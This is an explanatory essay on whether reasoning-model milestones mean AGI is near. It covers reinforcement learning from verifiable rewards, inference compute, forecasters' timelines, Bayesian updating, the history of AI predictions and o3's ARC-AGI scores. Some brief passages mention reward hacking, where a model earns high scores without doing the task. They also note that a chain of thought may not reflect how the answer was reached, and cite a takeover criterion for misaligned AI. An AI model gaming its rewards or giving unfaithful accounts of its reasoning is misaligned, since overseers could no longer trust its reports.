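# Do announced reasoning-model milestones mean that AGI is near?

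## What a reasoning model is and how a milestone can be evidence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work at least as well as people do. Researchers have been forecasting it since the 1950s. In September 2024 the American company OpenAI released an early version of o1, the first of the reasoning models, which are language models that write out long intermediate steps before they answer. AI companies have since announced many results from such models, including exam scores, mathematical proofs and reports of AI doing part of AI research. Many people, including some who run the companies, have taken these milestones as signs that AGI is close or already here. To judge whether they are right, we need to understand how the models produce their results and how a result today can be evidence about when AGI will arrive.

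### How a language model learns to reason

A language model is first trained to predict text. Its developers run it over an enormous collection of writing and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that it gives a high probability to whatever token (a word or piece of a word) comes next. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that one such collection contained 14.8 trillion tokens. This stage produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but will often follow a hard maths problem with something fluent and wrong.

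Before 2024, the main further stage was training on human preferences, which made models more helpful to talk to. By 2022, researchers had also found that models did better on problems with several steps if the user asked them to write out the steps. This intermediate text is called a chain of thought. It helps partly because a model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so a longer answer allows more computation and provides somewhere to keep partial results.

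Developers train a reasoning model to write out a chain of thought without being asked. They use reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts problems whose answers can be checked automatically and receives a reward when it succeeds. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) identifies the absence of human feedback as the main difference from earlier preference training.

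One of DeepSeek's own examples shows how the loop works. With 3 substituted for a letter, the problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of √(3 − √(3 + x)) = x. The model writes 16 attempts, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. Suppose that in one attempt the model squares both sides twice, gets x⁴ − 6x² − x + 6 = 0, adds the four roots and answers 0. In another, it gets the same roots but checks each in the original equation, finds that only x = 1 works, and answers 1.

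A program then compares each final answer with the stored one. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) states the usual rule, which is a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. (DeepSeek also rewarded correct formatting, which is ignored here.) The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The program then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the right attempts slightly more likely and those in the wrong attempts slightly less likely. DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, with 32 problems in each.

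The model learns to check its roots without being told to, because attempts that include the check succeed more often and training reinforces them. During training, the average accuracy of DeepSeek's model on the 2024 AIME, a competition exam for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, although length was not part of the reward.

If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, each score equals the group average and the model learns nothing from that problem. The model can therefore learn only from problems it already solves sometimes. This limit matters for forecasts, and it is why researchers disagree about whether this training creates abilities or brings out ones the base model already had.

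Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found evidence for the more modest reading. Training had raised a small open model's score on 120 AIME problems from 10% to 19%. They had the untrained version write the answers, substituting the trained version's preferred token only where the two disagreed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90% of the gain. Forcing the untrained model to begin with the word "Alright" recovered about a third of it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues instead that practice on solvable sub-tasks lets a model build chains of reasoning that it could not produce before.

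These positions may be closer than they look. If the steps of a 20-step task are independent, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish the task about once in 90 tries, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish it two times in three. Improving an existing skill can therefore make a new kind of task possible. This fits what AI researchers told 80,000 Hours, a careers and research organisation, in early 2026. They said that older models failed almost every software task that would take a person much more than ten minutes, however long the models had to think, while newer ones often managed tasks that would take a person several hours.

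A firmer limit is that this training method needs a way to check answers, which exists for arithmetic and computer code. DeepSeek's researchers warned that a dependable reward is hard to construct for writing, and that when another model supplies the reward, the model in training may find ways to earn high scores without doing the task well. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of an AI that would have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés before it learned by this method to run a profitable one. Much of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from different views on how far skill at checkable problems carries over to messy tasks with unclear goals and slow feedback.

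A reasoning model's chain of thought is weak evidence of how it reached its answer, even when the chain looks impressive. The reward depends only on the final answer, and *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that the answer may not depend on the written steps.

### Thinking longer at answer time

A developer pays to train a model once, but somebody has to pay for inference compute, the computation a model uses to answer, with every question. Developers could already use more inference compute before reasoning models existed. For example, Minerva, an earlier Google model, went from 33.6% to 50.3% on a set of maths problems when it answered each problem many times and gave its most common answer (Stanford CS224R, 2026). Further tries stopped helping before the number reached 100. Long chains of thought gave developers a better way to use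 more computation to improve accuracy.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, shows how much a score can depend on the number of answers a model is allowed to generate. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4o, solved 12% of the 2024 AIME problems, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%, and choosing from 1,000 answers with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. A version of o1 with extra training in programming was also tested on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. It ranked in the 49th percentile under contest rules, which allowed 50 submissions per problem, and passed the gold-medal threshold when allowed 10,000.

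So scores can rise because a model reasons better or because it uses more computing power per question. Better reasoning stays in the model, but each further gain from computing power requires another increase, and chips and money limit how often that can happen.

### What counts as AGI, and when

The working definition above leaves plenty of room for dispute. George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), points out that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. Forecasters who use the same word are often forecasting different events. Ord collected several medians, each the year by which a forecaster thinks the event as likely as not to have happened, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. They stood as follows in March 2026:

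| Forecaster | What the AI must do | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario | Match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | Learn any white-collar job as readily as a person does | 2032 |
| Toby Ord | Be able to take over the world if misaligned, and double the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 |
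| Ege Erdil, economist and AI forecaster | Automate remote work completely | 2045 |

That spread comes partly from disagreement about the pace of progress and partly from the use of different criteria. The effect of the criteria is easier to see when one person forecasts two of them. In April 2025 Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, gave a median of 2030 for a superhuman programmer and 2031 for AGI.

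A single year also leaves out most of what a forecaster believes. A timeline is a spread of probability over dates. Kokotajlo's, as Ord reports it, peaks in 2028 (the mode, or single most likely year) but gives only a 27% chance that AGI will have arrived by then. The median is 2030, and the middle 80% of the probability runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Most timelines are lopsided in this way, with the median later than the mode, because AGI cannot arrive in the past but could take a very long time.

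This is how Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) could set *AI 2027* in 2027, their modal year, without expecting AGI by then. Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to AI Futures' *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In that post, the same group complained that newspapers had compared their old mode with their new medians and reported the difference as a delay. Such a comparison can make a forecast appear to slip by years even if none of its probabilities have changed.

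Forecasts can also be conditional. Since mid-2026, the group has assumed in its forecasts that development goes as fast as is technically feasible (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026), so a government slowing it down would not prove the forecasts wrong.

### How much a milestone should move a forecast

If a timeline is a spread of probability, a milestone is evidence to the extent that it should change the spread. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* states that the posterior odds (the odds after the news) equal the prior odds (the odds before it) times the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the milestone if AGI is near, divided by the chance of seeing it if AGI is not near.

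Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within five years, which is odds of 1 to 4. A company then announces a milestone that, in this person's view, had a 90% chance of happening if AGI is near and a 30% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 90/30, or 3, so the odds become 3 to 4 and the probability rises to 3/7, or about 43%. If the milestone instead had a 75% chance of happening when AGI is not near, the ratio would be 1.2, the odds would become 1.2 to 4, and the probability would rise to only about 23%.

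The same sums show what to conclude if the milestone fails to appear:

| Chance if AGI is near | Chance if it is not | 20% becomes, if the milestone arrives | 20% becomes, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 43% | 3% |
| 90% | 75% | 23% | 9% |

In the lower row, success adds 3 points and failure subtracts 11. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains the general rule that a likely small shift in one direction has to balance an unlikely large shift in the other. The probability after the milestone also can't exceed the prior divided by the overall chance the person had given the milestone, so someone who was 90% sure it would happen can go from 20% to 22% at most. A milestone that everyone expected therefore shouldn't change anyone's estimate much, however impressive it is.

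Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* uses witch trials, in which both fleeing and staying put were taken as proof of guilt, to illustrate the error of counting every outcome as support for the same conclusion. Enthusiasts make a version of this mistake if they take every solved benchmark as a sign of AGI and every failure as a sign of a badly designed test. So do sceptics who decide, each time a model passes, that the test never measured intelligence. Both groups can avoid this by saying in advance what a pass or a failure would show.

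The evidence from different milestones also overlaps. If one mathematics contest result has a likelihood ratio of 3, a second a month later does not bring the combined ratio to 9, because the first had already made the second likely whether or not AGI is near.

The percentages in such calculations are judgements, but they can show where two people disagree. Both may accept that a milestone was likely if AGI is near and still differ widely over how likely it was if AGI is not near.

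### Questions to put to each case

Four questions help to fill in the numbers, and the o1 announcement is a convenient one to try them on.

- What did the test measure? OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer a set of hard science questions, and o1 beat them. The company added that this did not make o1 more capable than a PhD "in all respects". It had measured skill at answering questions of that kind.
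- Under what conditions did the model take the test, and at what cost? On the AIME the answer separates 74% from 93%.
- Who announced the result, and what did they stand to gain? Musser notes that the idea of AGI has steered trillions of dollars in investment. A company's figures can be accurate and still be the ones it chose to publish, and since it would look for something impressive to announce in any case, the mere existence of an announcement says little. Findings that cut against the company's interest deserve more weight. OpenAI also reported that on some natural-language tasks human judges did not prefer o1-preview to the older model.
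- What would people have seen by now if AGI were far off? This is the hardest to answer and it usually decides the matter. Ord observes that AI has gone from poor scores to near-perfect ones on benchmark after benchmark, and that nobody knows whether one more layer of ability remains to master or ten. Developers can train directly for whatever a program can check, so rapid gains on exams and coding contests are likely in either case. Success at long, messy work that nobody had trained the model for would be much harder to explain if AGI were decades away.

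## Dated predictions of human-level AI from the 1950s to 2023

Experts have promised AGI almost since the field began, as people who doubt that it is near often point out. But their record is more mixed than its reputation, and since 2020 many forecasters have underestimated AI progress.

### The first forecasts

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, gave a talk he had written with his colleague Allen Newell. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long passages of it. Simon said that the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. He gave no date for that, but he did give dates for narrower feats, such as a computer becoming world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world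 champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline.

Luke Muehlhauser tracked down many early forecasts and read them in context for *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* (2016), a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The mathematician I. J. Good gave dates most freely. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 13 and 30 years. In 1962 he named 1978 as the year when machines would begin to design better machines. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses anybody at every intellectual activity, would be built in the twentieth century. By 1970 his date was 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than the date he had given in 1962.

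Marvin Minsky (died 2016), another founder of the field, said in 1961 that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". In 1967 he wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

The most extreme prediction attributed to Minsky is probably not his. In the *Life* magazine article *Meet Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) quoted him as saying that a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" was three to eight years away. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser points out that the article also calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and claims that the robot Shakey could roam the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later said that he had shared his colleague John McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might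 take anywhere from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky holding that view before 1981, so it is uncertain what Minsky believed in 1970.

Muehlhauser also defends Simon's best-known prediction, from 1960, that machines would within twenty years be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". He doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs. This is weaker than his defence of Minsky. People can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines are better at all of them, so Simon's caveat does little to weaken his claim about what machines would be able to do.

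### Caution and disappointment

Other scientists were more careful. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, said in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer from any that existed. He wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. When Minsky offered bets about what computers would eventually do, John Pierce, head of research at Bell Labs, asked, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?"

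The best evidence of what ordinary researchers thought is a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, which the British AI researcher Donald Michie published in 1973. AI Impacts (2015), a group that collects and studies AI forecasts, says it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. The first two groups were wrong unless today's systems count as human-level, and the third may still be right.

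Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes that the median answer in Michie's poll was fifty years, compared with thirty to forty in almost all later surveys. The main historical collection has only eleven other predictions from before 1980, and the poll had several times that many respondents. The idea that everyone in early AI expected quick success therefore rests on a few people who chose to make public statements.

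Disappointment had already set in by then. In 1966 an official American committee found that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and saw no immediate prospect of it, and the US government cancelled its funding for translation projects. The mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council in July 1972. His report, *Artificial Intelligence*, has a section titled "Past Disappointments", and after the report the British government ended support for AI research at all but two universities. Danny Hillis, who first visited MIT's AI laboratory in 1974, recalled its early successes a few years later: "The simple demonstrations turned out to be just that."

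Muehlhauser found only one period, from 1956 to 1973, in which prominent researchers often described human-level AI as a few decades away, although the hype is usually said to have returned every decade or so. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow task. One of them saved the computer maker DEC an estimated $40 million a year by configuring its customers' orders. The historical collection contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, and none of them had much to do with expert systems. AI researchers coined the term "AI winter" in 1984, while the field was still attracting heavy investment, to warn each other about inflated expectations.

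### Dates from the speed of computers

The next well-known forecasts extrapolated the falling price of computing. The roboticist Hans Moravec explained his method most fully, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He started with the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 100 trillion. He calculated that a computer that fast would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s if prices kept falling at the same rate.

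That date was for hardware. Moravec gave a later date for intelligence, writing in *Rise of the Robots* that robots with computers of this speed would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. In 2009 he moved the hardware date to between 2029 and 2039.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge relied on the same trend in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which predicted that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", whether through AI or by enhancing people. The writer Charles Platt had remarked that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge added a range of dates to keep the deadline from moving indefinitely: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

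The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, under rules set out in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002). To pass, a machine must be able to pass for a person in conversation, which is a different and probably lower bar than AGI. In a later book, Kurzweil predicted that the "singularity", his term for a rupture in human affairs brought on by machine intelligence, would come around 2045, according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015).

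Readers can check the arithmetic in these forecasts, but the weak point is the inference that a fast enough computer will be intelligent. In a companion review of AI timelines, Muehlhauser objected that estimates of the brain's computing power differ by many orders of magnitude, and that most AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck. He noted that computers had probably matched the computing power of a honeybee's brain for quite a while, yet nobody could build a robot that lived like a bee.

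### Is AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a collection of 257 predictions that two researchers had compiled by searching the literature from 1950 on. They had compiled it for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with advanced AI. Of the 257 predictions, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each of these to one year. He took the midpoint if a predictor gave a range, and the stated year if a predictor gave it a 50% chance. If a predictor had dated only a weaker or a superhuman AI, Armstrong used that date unchanged.

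The most common forecast put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead. About a third of the 62 predictions that the paper classed as expert (34%) and 39% of the 33 it classed as non-expert fell between 16 and 25 years from the time of writing. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. People still repeat Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion that experts predicted dates no better than non-experts, but it rests on a mistake.

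Katja Grace explained the mistake in 2016 on the blog of AI Impacts. The published spreadsheet had no column recording who was an expert. It had a column for how each prediction was justified, and one possible entry was "expert authority", which apparently meant that the prediction rested on an expert's unexplained judgement. Exactly 62 predictions had that entry. An AI researcher who gave an argument had therefore counted as a non-expert, while a journalist who relied on researchers' opinions could count as an expert. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the error, and Armstrong supplied new figures that sorted predictors by background:

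| Predictor's background | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. They suggest that predictions varied a good deal with the forecaster's background, and that people who worked on AGI itself gave the shortest timelines. They don't show which group was right. After the correction, predictions still tended to fall 10 to 25 years ahead in every group except the last.

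The resemblance between failed and open predictions is also weak evidence that the open ones will fail, because it reflects how far ahead people like to predict. A prediction made in 1965 that human-level AI was twenty years away could be judged wrong by 1985, but the same prediction made in 2010 can't be judged wrong until 2030.

Critics have proposed several biases to explain the pattern. People who think AI will come soon are more likely to go into AI, and editors are more likely to publish a near date than a remote one. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) judged these two selection biases the only substantial ones with much plausibility. It guessed that relying on enthusiasts makes the median predicted date about two decades earlier, and that relying on volunteered statements makes it less than one decade earlier. Armstrong's table fits the first guess, though it can't separate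 optimism from better knowledge.

According to the "Maes-Garreau law", people predict that AI will arrive just before their deaths, in time to save them. Armstrong and Sotala tested this on 55 predictions by comparing each predicted date with the predictor's life expectancy. Only 12 fell within five years of it, so they rejected the law. The spreadsheet error did not affect this test.

The third suspected pattern is a fixed-period habit, in which people give the same number of years until human-level AI whenever they are asked. Muehlhauser judged by eye, from a chart of past forecasts, that the median predicted date had moved later by about one year per calendar year. He suggested that people with no real idea settle on 10 to 50 years because anything sooner seems to need a visible path and anything later seems overconfident. A chart of different people's forecasts is a poor test of this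 habit. A better test is to ask the same kind of people the same questions several years apart.

### What researchers said in 2016, 2022 and 2023

Grace and her colleagues did this with researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay of 2023, compares the first two rounds, and the third appeared as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Each asked about human-level AI in two ways. One question asked when unaided machines would accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other came after some questions about particular jobs and asked when machines could be built to do the same for every occupation. These are the median years for a 50% chance:

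| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | about 740 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The dates for occupations, in the last column, should therefore be no later than the dates for tasks beside them. Instead they are 69 to 105 years later, a gap longer than the whole history of AI research. Alexander observes that most of these researchers worked on things like computer vision and may never have thought about the question before, so the wording could shape an answer they were making up on the spot. Anyone who quotes "the experts' date" from these surveys has therefore chosen one wording over another.

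The surveys give mixed evidence on whether researchers tend to predict human-level AI a fixed number of years away. The predicted date for "every task" hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, so the predicted wait shrank, as it would if researchers had a particular year in mind. Respondents also gave dates for 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. Alexander found that those dates slipped by a median of three years, halfway between the zero expected if researchers had named fixed dates and the six expected if they had named fixed distances.

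### Forecasters who expected too little

In 2023, Alexander graded the 2016 milestone forecasts. Six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast, and six had come later or were overdue. Some of the grading was subjective, but the panel showed no bias towards optimism. It correctly forecast that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023.

The 2022 panel did much worse. Nine milestones came sooner than its median forecasts and none came later. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being met so early. ChatGPT appeared about three months after the survey closed and met five milestones that the panel had put between four and ten years away. The panel also gave future dates to things AI had already done, such as beating champions at poker. It expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2037, 29 years sooner than the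 2016 panel had forecast, but AI systems were proving such theorems by 2026.

Skilled forecasters made the same kind of error. A 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence recounts a contest that the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran in mid-2021 with "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions. They predicted the best AI scores a year ahead on two benchmarks, MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, and MATH, a set of competition problems for high-school students:

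| Benchmark | Best score when the benchmark appeared | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | about 7% | about 13% | 50% |

The forecasters had considered anything above 20% on MATH extremely unlikely, and Steinhardt's own forecast was even lower. He did far better the next year, when the true scores landed near the middle of his predicted ranges. So forecasters can learn from this kind of miss when they get the results quickly, but nobody forecasting AGI gets that sort of feedback.

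Forecasters have overestimated some aspects of AI development and underestimated others. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts and gives more weight to users with good records. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. The forecasts showed no overall bias, but forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and of the number of research papers. They had also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as technology companies' market value, though chance could explain that.

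Prieto thought this might show that AI advances quickly on well-defined tests while its effects on the world lag behind. He had doubts about this interpretation. Some of the computing questions concerned supercomputers that do little AI work, and most of the questions closed before or soon after ChatGPT appeared. Still, the tournament offers a reason not to assume that a surprising benchmark score means equally surprising changes elsewhere.

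Metaculus also hosted standing questions about when AGI would arrive, and the forecasts swung widely. The easier version required a system that could, among other things, pass a Turing test, do well on a college entrance exam and play video games. Alexander reports that its forecast began at 2055, fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and later rose by about 15 years for no clear reason. It fell sharply again in April 2022, just after Google published a paper on a language model called PaLM. The paper mostly confirmed that larger models kept improving as researchers had expected. ChatGPT and GPT-4 astonished the public but hardly moved the forecast.

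A forecast based on an explicit model was only somewhat steadier. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy refined Moravec's approach by estimating when somebody could afford to train an AI with as much computing power as a human brain. Her median estimate for when AI could do everything people do was 2052. Two years later she moved it to 2040, partly because language models had impressed her more than she had expected. Forecasters' dates have swung again since 2024.

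### Does past failure show that AGI is far off?

Sceptics who reject current predictions because all earlier ones were wrong are relying on a false premise. Only 15 of the 95 predictions in the 2012 study had failed by then. More have failed since, but Vinge's range and Kurzweil's bet still have a few years to run. People who expected slow progress have been wrong as well. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had thought that anything remotely like a human mind was hundreds of years away, and Planned Obsolescence quotes him saying that the speed of recent progress had caught him completely off guard.

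Even if every past prediction had failed, that would be little evidence of when AGI will arrive. Simon's and Good's predictions failed whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2130. Because their failure is equally certain in both cases, its likelihood ratio under Bayes' rule is 1, so it is not evidence for one future date over another.

The failures do affect how far a new forecast should move anyone. In the earlier worked example, news that was three times as likely if AGI was near raised a 20% chance to 43%. Prominent researchers saying "soon" could count as news of that kind. But someone impressed by the history might think researchers would say it 90% of the time when it was true and 80% of the time when it was not, in which case the chance rises only to 22%. If researchers always say "soon", it stays at 20%. Distrust of forecasters is not enough to lower the estimate below 20%, because that would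 require thinking researchers are more likely to say "soon" when AGI is far away than when it is close.

One could estimate a starting figure from the failures alone, using Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for the chance of something that has never happened in a given number of tries. If each year since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, the field's founding meeting, counts as one failed try, there have been 70. The rule then gives a chance of 10/81, or about 12%, that AGI arrives within the next ten years, and 20/91, or about 22%, within twenty. This calculation uses no other knowledge about AI, but even these figures are too high to support a confident claim that AGI won't arrive soon.

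They also treat every year as an equal try, which is hard to defend. Muehlhauser cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that industry had probably invested more in AI in the five years or so before 2016 than governments had since the field began. If tries are counted by money or computing power, most of them are recent, and the same formula gives a higher chance for the coming decade, so the case for a longer wait has to rest on obstacles that money doesn't remove.

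The history supports wider timelines. Armstrong and Sotala drew this conclusion, which doesn't depend on the mistaken part of their paper. Alexander adds that people tend to widen their timelines only in the direction they already lean, so those who expect a long wait treat bad forecasting as a reason to predict a longer one, and vice versa. By his summary, the forecasts available in 2023 put AI able to do anything people can do 10 to 40 years away, with a wide margin of error in both directions.

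The early researchers' more instructive mistake was about what a milestone would prove. Many believed that a machine could play great chess only if its makers had found the principles behind all intelligent behaviour, so they would have treated such a machine as very strong evidence of progress towards human-level AI. Deep Blue then won with specialised chips that were almost no use beyond chess. On Moravec's figures, the chips made it as fast at chess as a general-purpose computer 3,000 times more powerful than Deep Blue was at anything else.

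Some people saw the difficulty at the time. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique of the field's methods that most AI researchers ignored or misrepresented. Muehlhauser expected the critique to be poor but concluded that it was largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus and Shannon both looked at what the programs of the day did badly and asked whether further work along the same lines would fix it, since there was not yet a long record of failed predictions to argue from.

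## OpenAI's o3, the ARC-AGI puzzles and the cost of thinking longer

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI presented o3, the successor to o1, three months after releasing o1's early version. It did very well in mathematics and programming, as expected. It also scored up to 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles on which language models had done badly for years. Ordinary people can solve most of these puzzles without training, so this result was harder to attribute to practice on exam questions.

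### What the puzzles test

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, typically three. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) gives "objects fall down" as an example of a rule. One pair might show a blue square near the top of a grid, and then the same square on the bottom row. A second pair might show a red bar and a green L-shape that both drop. The test grid might contain four shapes in other colours, some above others, and most people would see at once that the shapes should fall and pile up. The solver has two attempts and must get every cell right. A language model receives the grids as rows of digits, with each digit standing for one of ten colours, so it first has to find the shapes in the numbers.

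The computer scientist François Chollet published the puzzles in 2019 with a definition of AGI. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) restates it as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills and solve novel problems for which nobody designed or trained it. A system that does nearly all human cognitive work might not meet this definition, because it might in principle have practised all of that work. Chollet wanted a test that practice could not beat, so every puzzle has its own rule. The rules draw only on ideas that children typically have before the age of four, such as counting, symmetry and the persistence of objects.

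For several years the test held up. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, scored 20%. Over the next four years developers increased the scale of their base models more than 10,000-fold, but the best score rose only to about 34%. Language models on their own did worse, with 0% for GPT-3 and 5% for GPT-4o. Contest entries that adapted a model afresh to each puzzle reached 55.5% in late 2024. The early version of o1 had managed only 18%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). (ARC Prize is the non-profit that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the contests.)

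The test was also a weaker measure of reasoning than its reputation suggested. Chollet and colleagues report that the 2020 entries had together solved 49% of the private puzzles, mostly by brute force, with programs that tried vast numbers of combinations of simple grid operations until one fitted the examples. A score below about 50% was therefore weak evidence of reasoning, though o3 scored well above that.

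### What o3 scored, and what it cost

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes the test. At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize ran o3 at two settings on 100 puzzles that it had not published:

| Setting | Attempts per puzzle | Score | Cost per puzzle | Time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 75.7% | $26 | 1.3 minutes |
| High | 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 | 13.8 minutes |

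ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle. The costs for o3 are estimates, because OpenAI never sold this version of the model. ARC Prize multiplied the number of tokens by the price of a comparable model, and later changed which model it used for comparison. It first estimated about $20 a puzzle for the low setting, then $200 in March 2025. The current estimate of $26 uses the price of o3-pro, a later OpenAI model.

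o3's high setting used about 172 times as much computation as its low setting and scored 11.8 percentage points higher. That is about 7.4 doublings of computation, or about 1.6 points per doubling. o1 had improved at almost the same rate on the AIME, where taking the most common of 64 answers instead of one, which is six doublings, added 9 points. If o3's rate had held, gaining the remaining 12.5 points would have cost about $1 million a puzzle.

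ARC Prize counted about 56,000 tokens per attempt at both settings, so o3 used the high setting's extra computation for more attempts, not longer ones. Critics who dismissed the result because it cost thousands of dollars a puzzle were objecting only to the last 12 points, which the high setting added. The low setting had already scored far above o1, although it still used about 335,000 tokens per puzzle.

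Whether o3 matched human performance depends on which people it is compared with. Two testers had scored 97% and 98% on the original private puzzles, while a larger panel of volunteers averaged 64% on the public ones. With a sample of only 100 puzzles, luck could also move o3's score of 87.5% by six or seven points in either direction.

### A breakthrough, but not AGI

Chollet had long argued that language models mostly memorise, which made his praise for o3 more credible. In ARC Prize's report he called it "a genuine breakthrough" and wrote that it could adapt to new tasks. He also wrote, "I don't think o3 is AGI yet". Even with 1,024 attempts, o3 failed about 9% of the public puzzles, including some that people find very easy.

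To explain the jump, Chollet described a language model as a store of millions of small programs learned from human text. The model fetches the program that best fits the prompt and runs it. This works well if the training data contained something similar, but a new kind of problem needs a new combination of programs. To solve the falling-shapes puzzle, for instance, a model must combine "find the connected shapes", "move each one down" and "stop when it meets something". Chollet thought o3 did this by writing out the combination as a chain of thought. He guessed that it searched many possible chains while a second model picked out the promising ones, much as a chess program searches through moves.

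He presented the part about search as speculation, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought it was wrong. Lambert, whom Melanie Mitchell quotes in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, thought o3 could be one language model writing its output in the ordinary way. OpenAI has not published the design, but Lambert's account needs fewer assumptions, because DeepSeek's model learned to check and correct itself within a single chain of thought, with no separate search.

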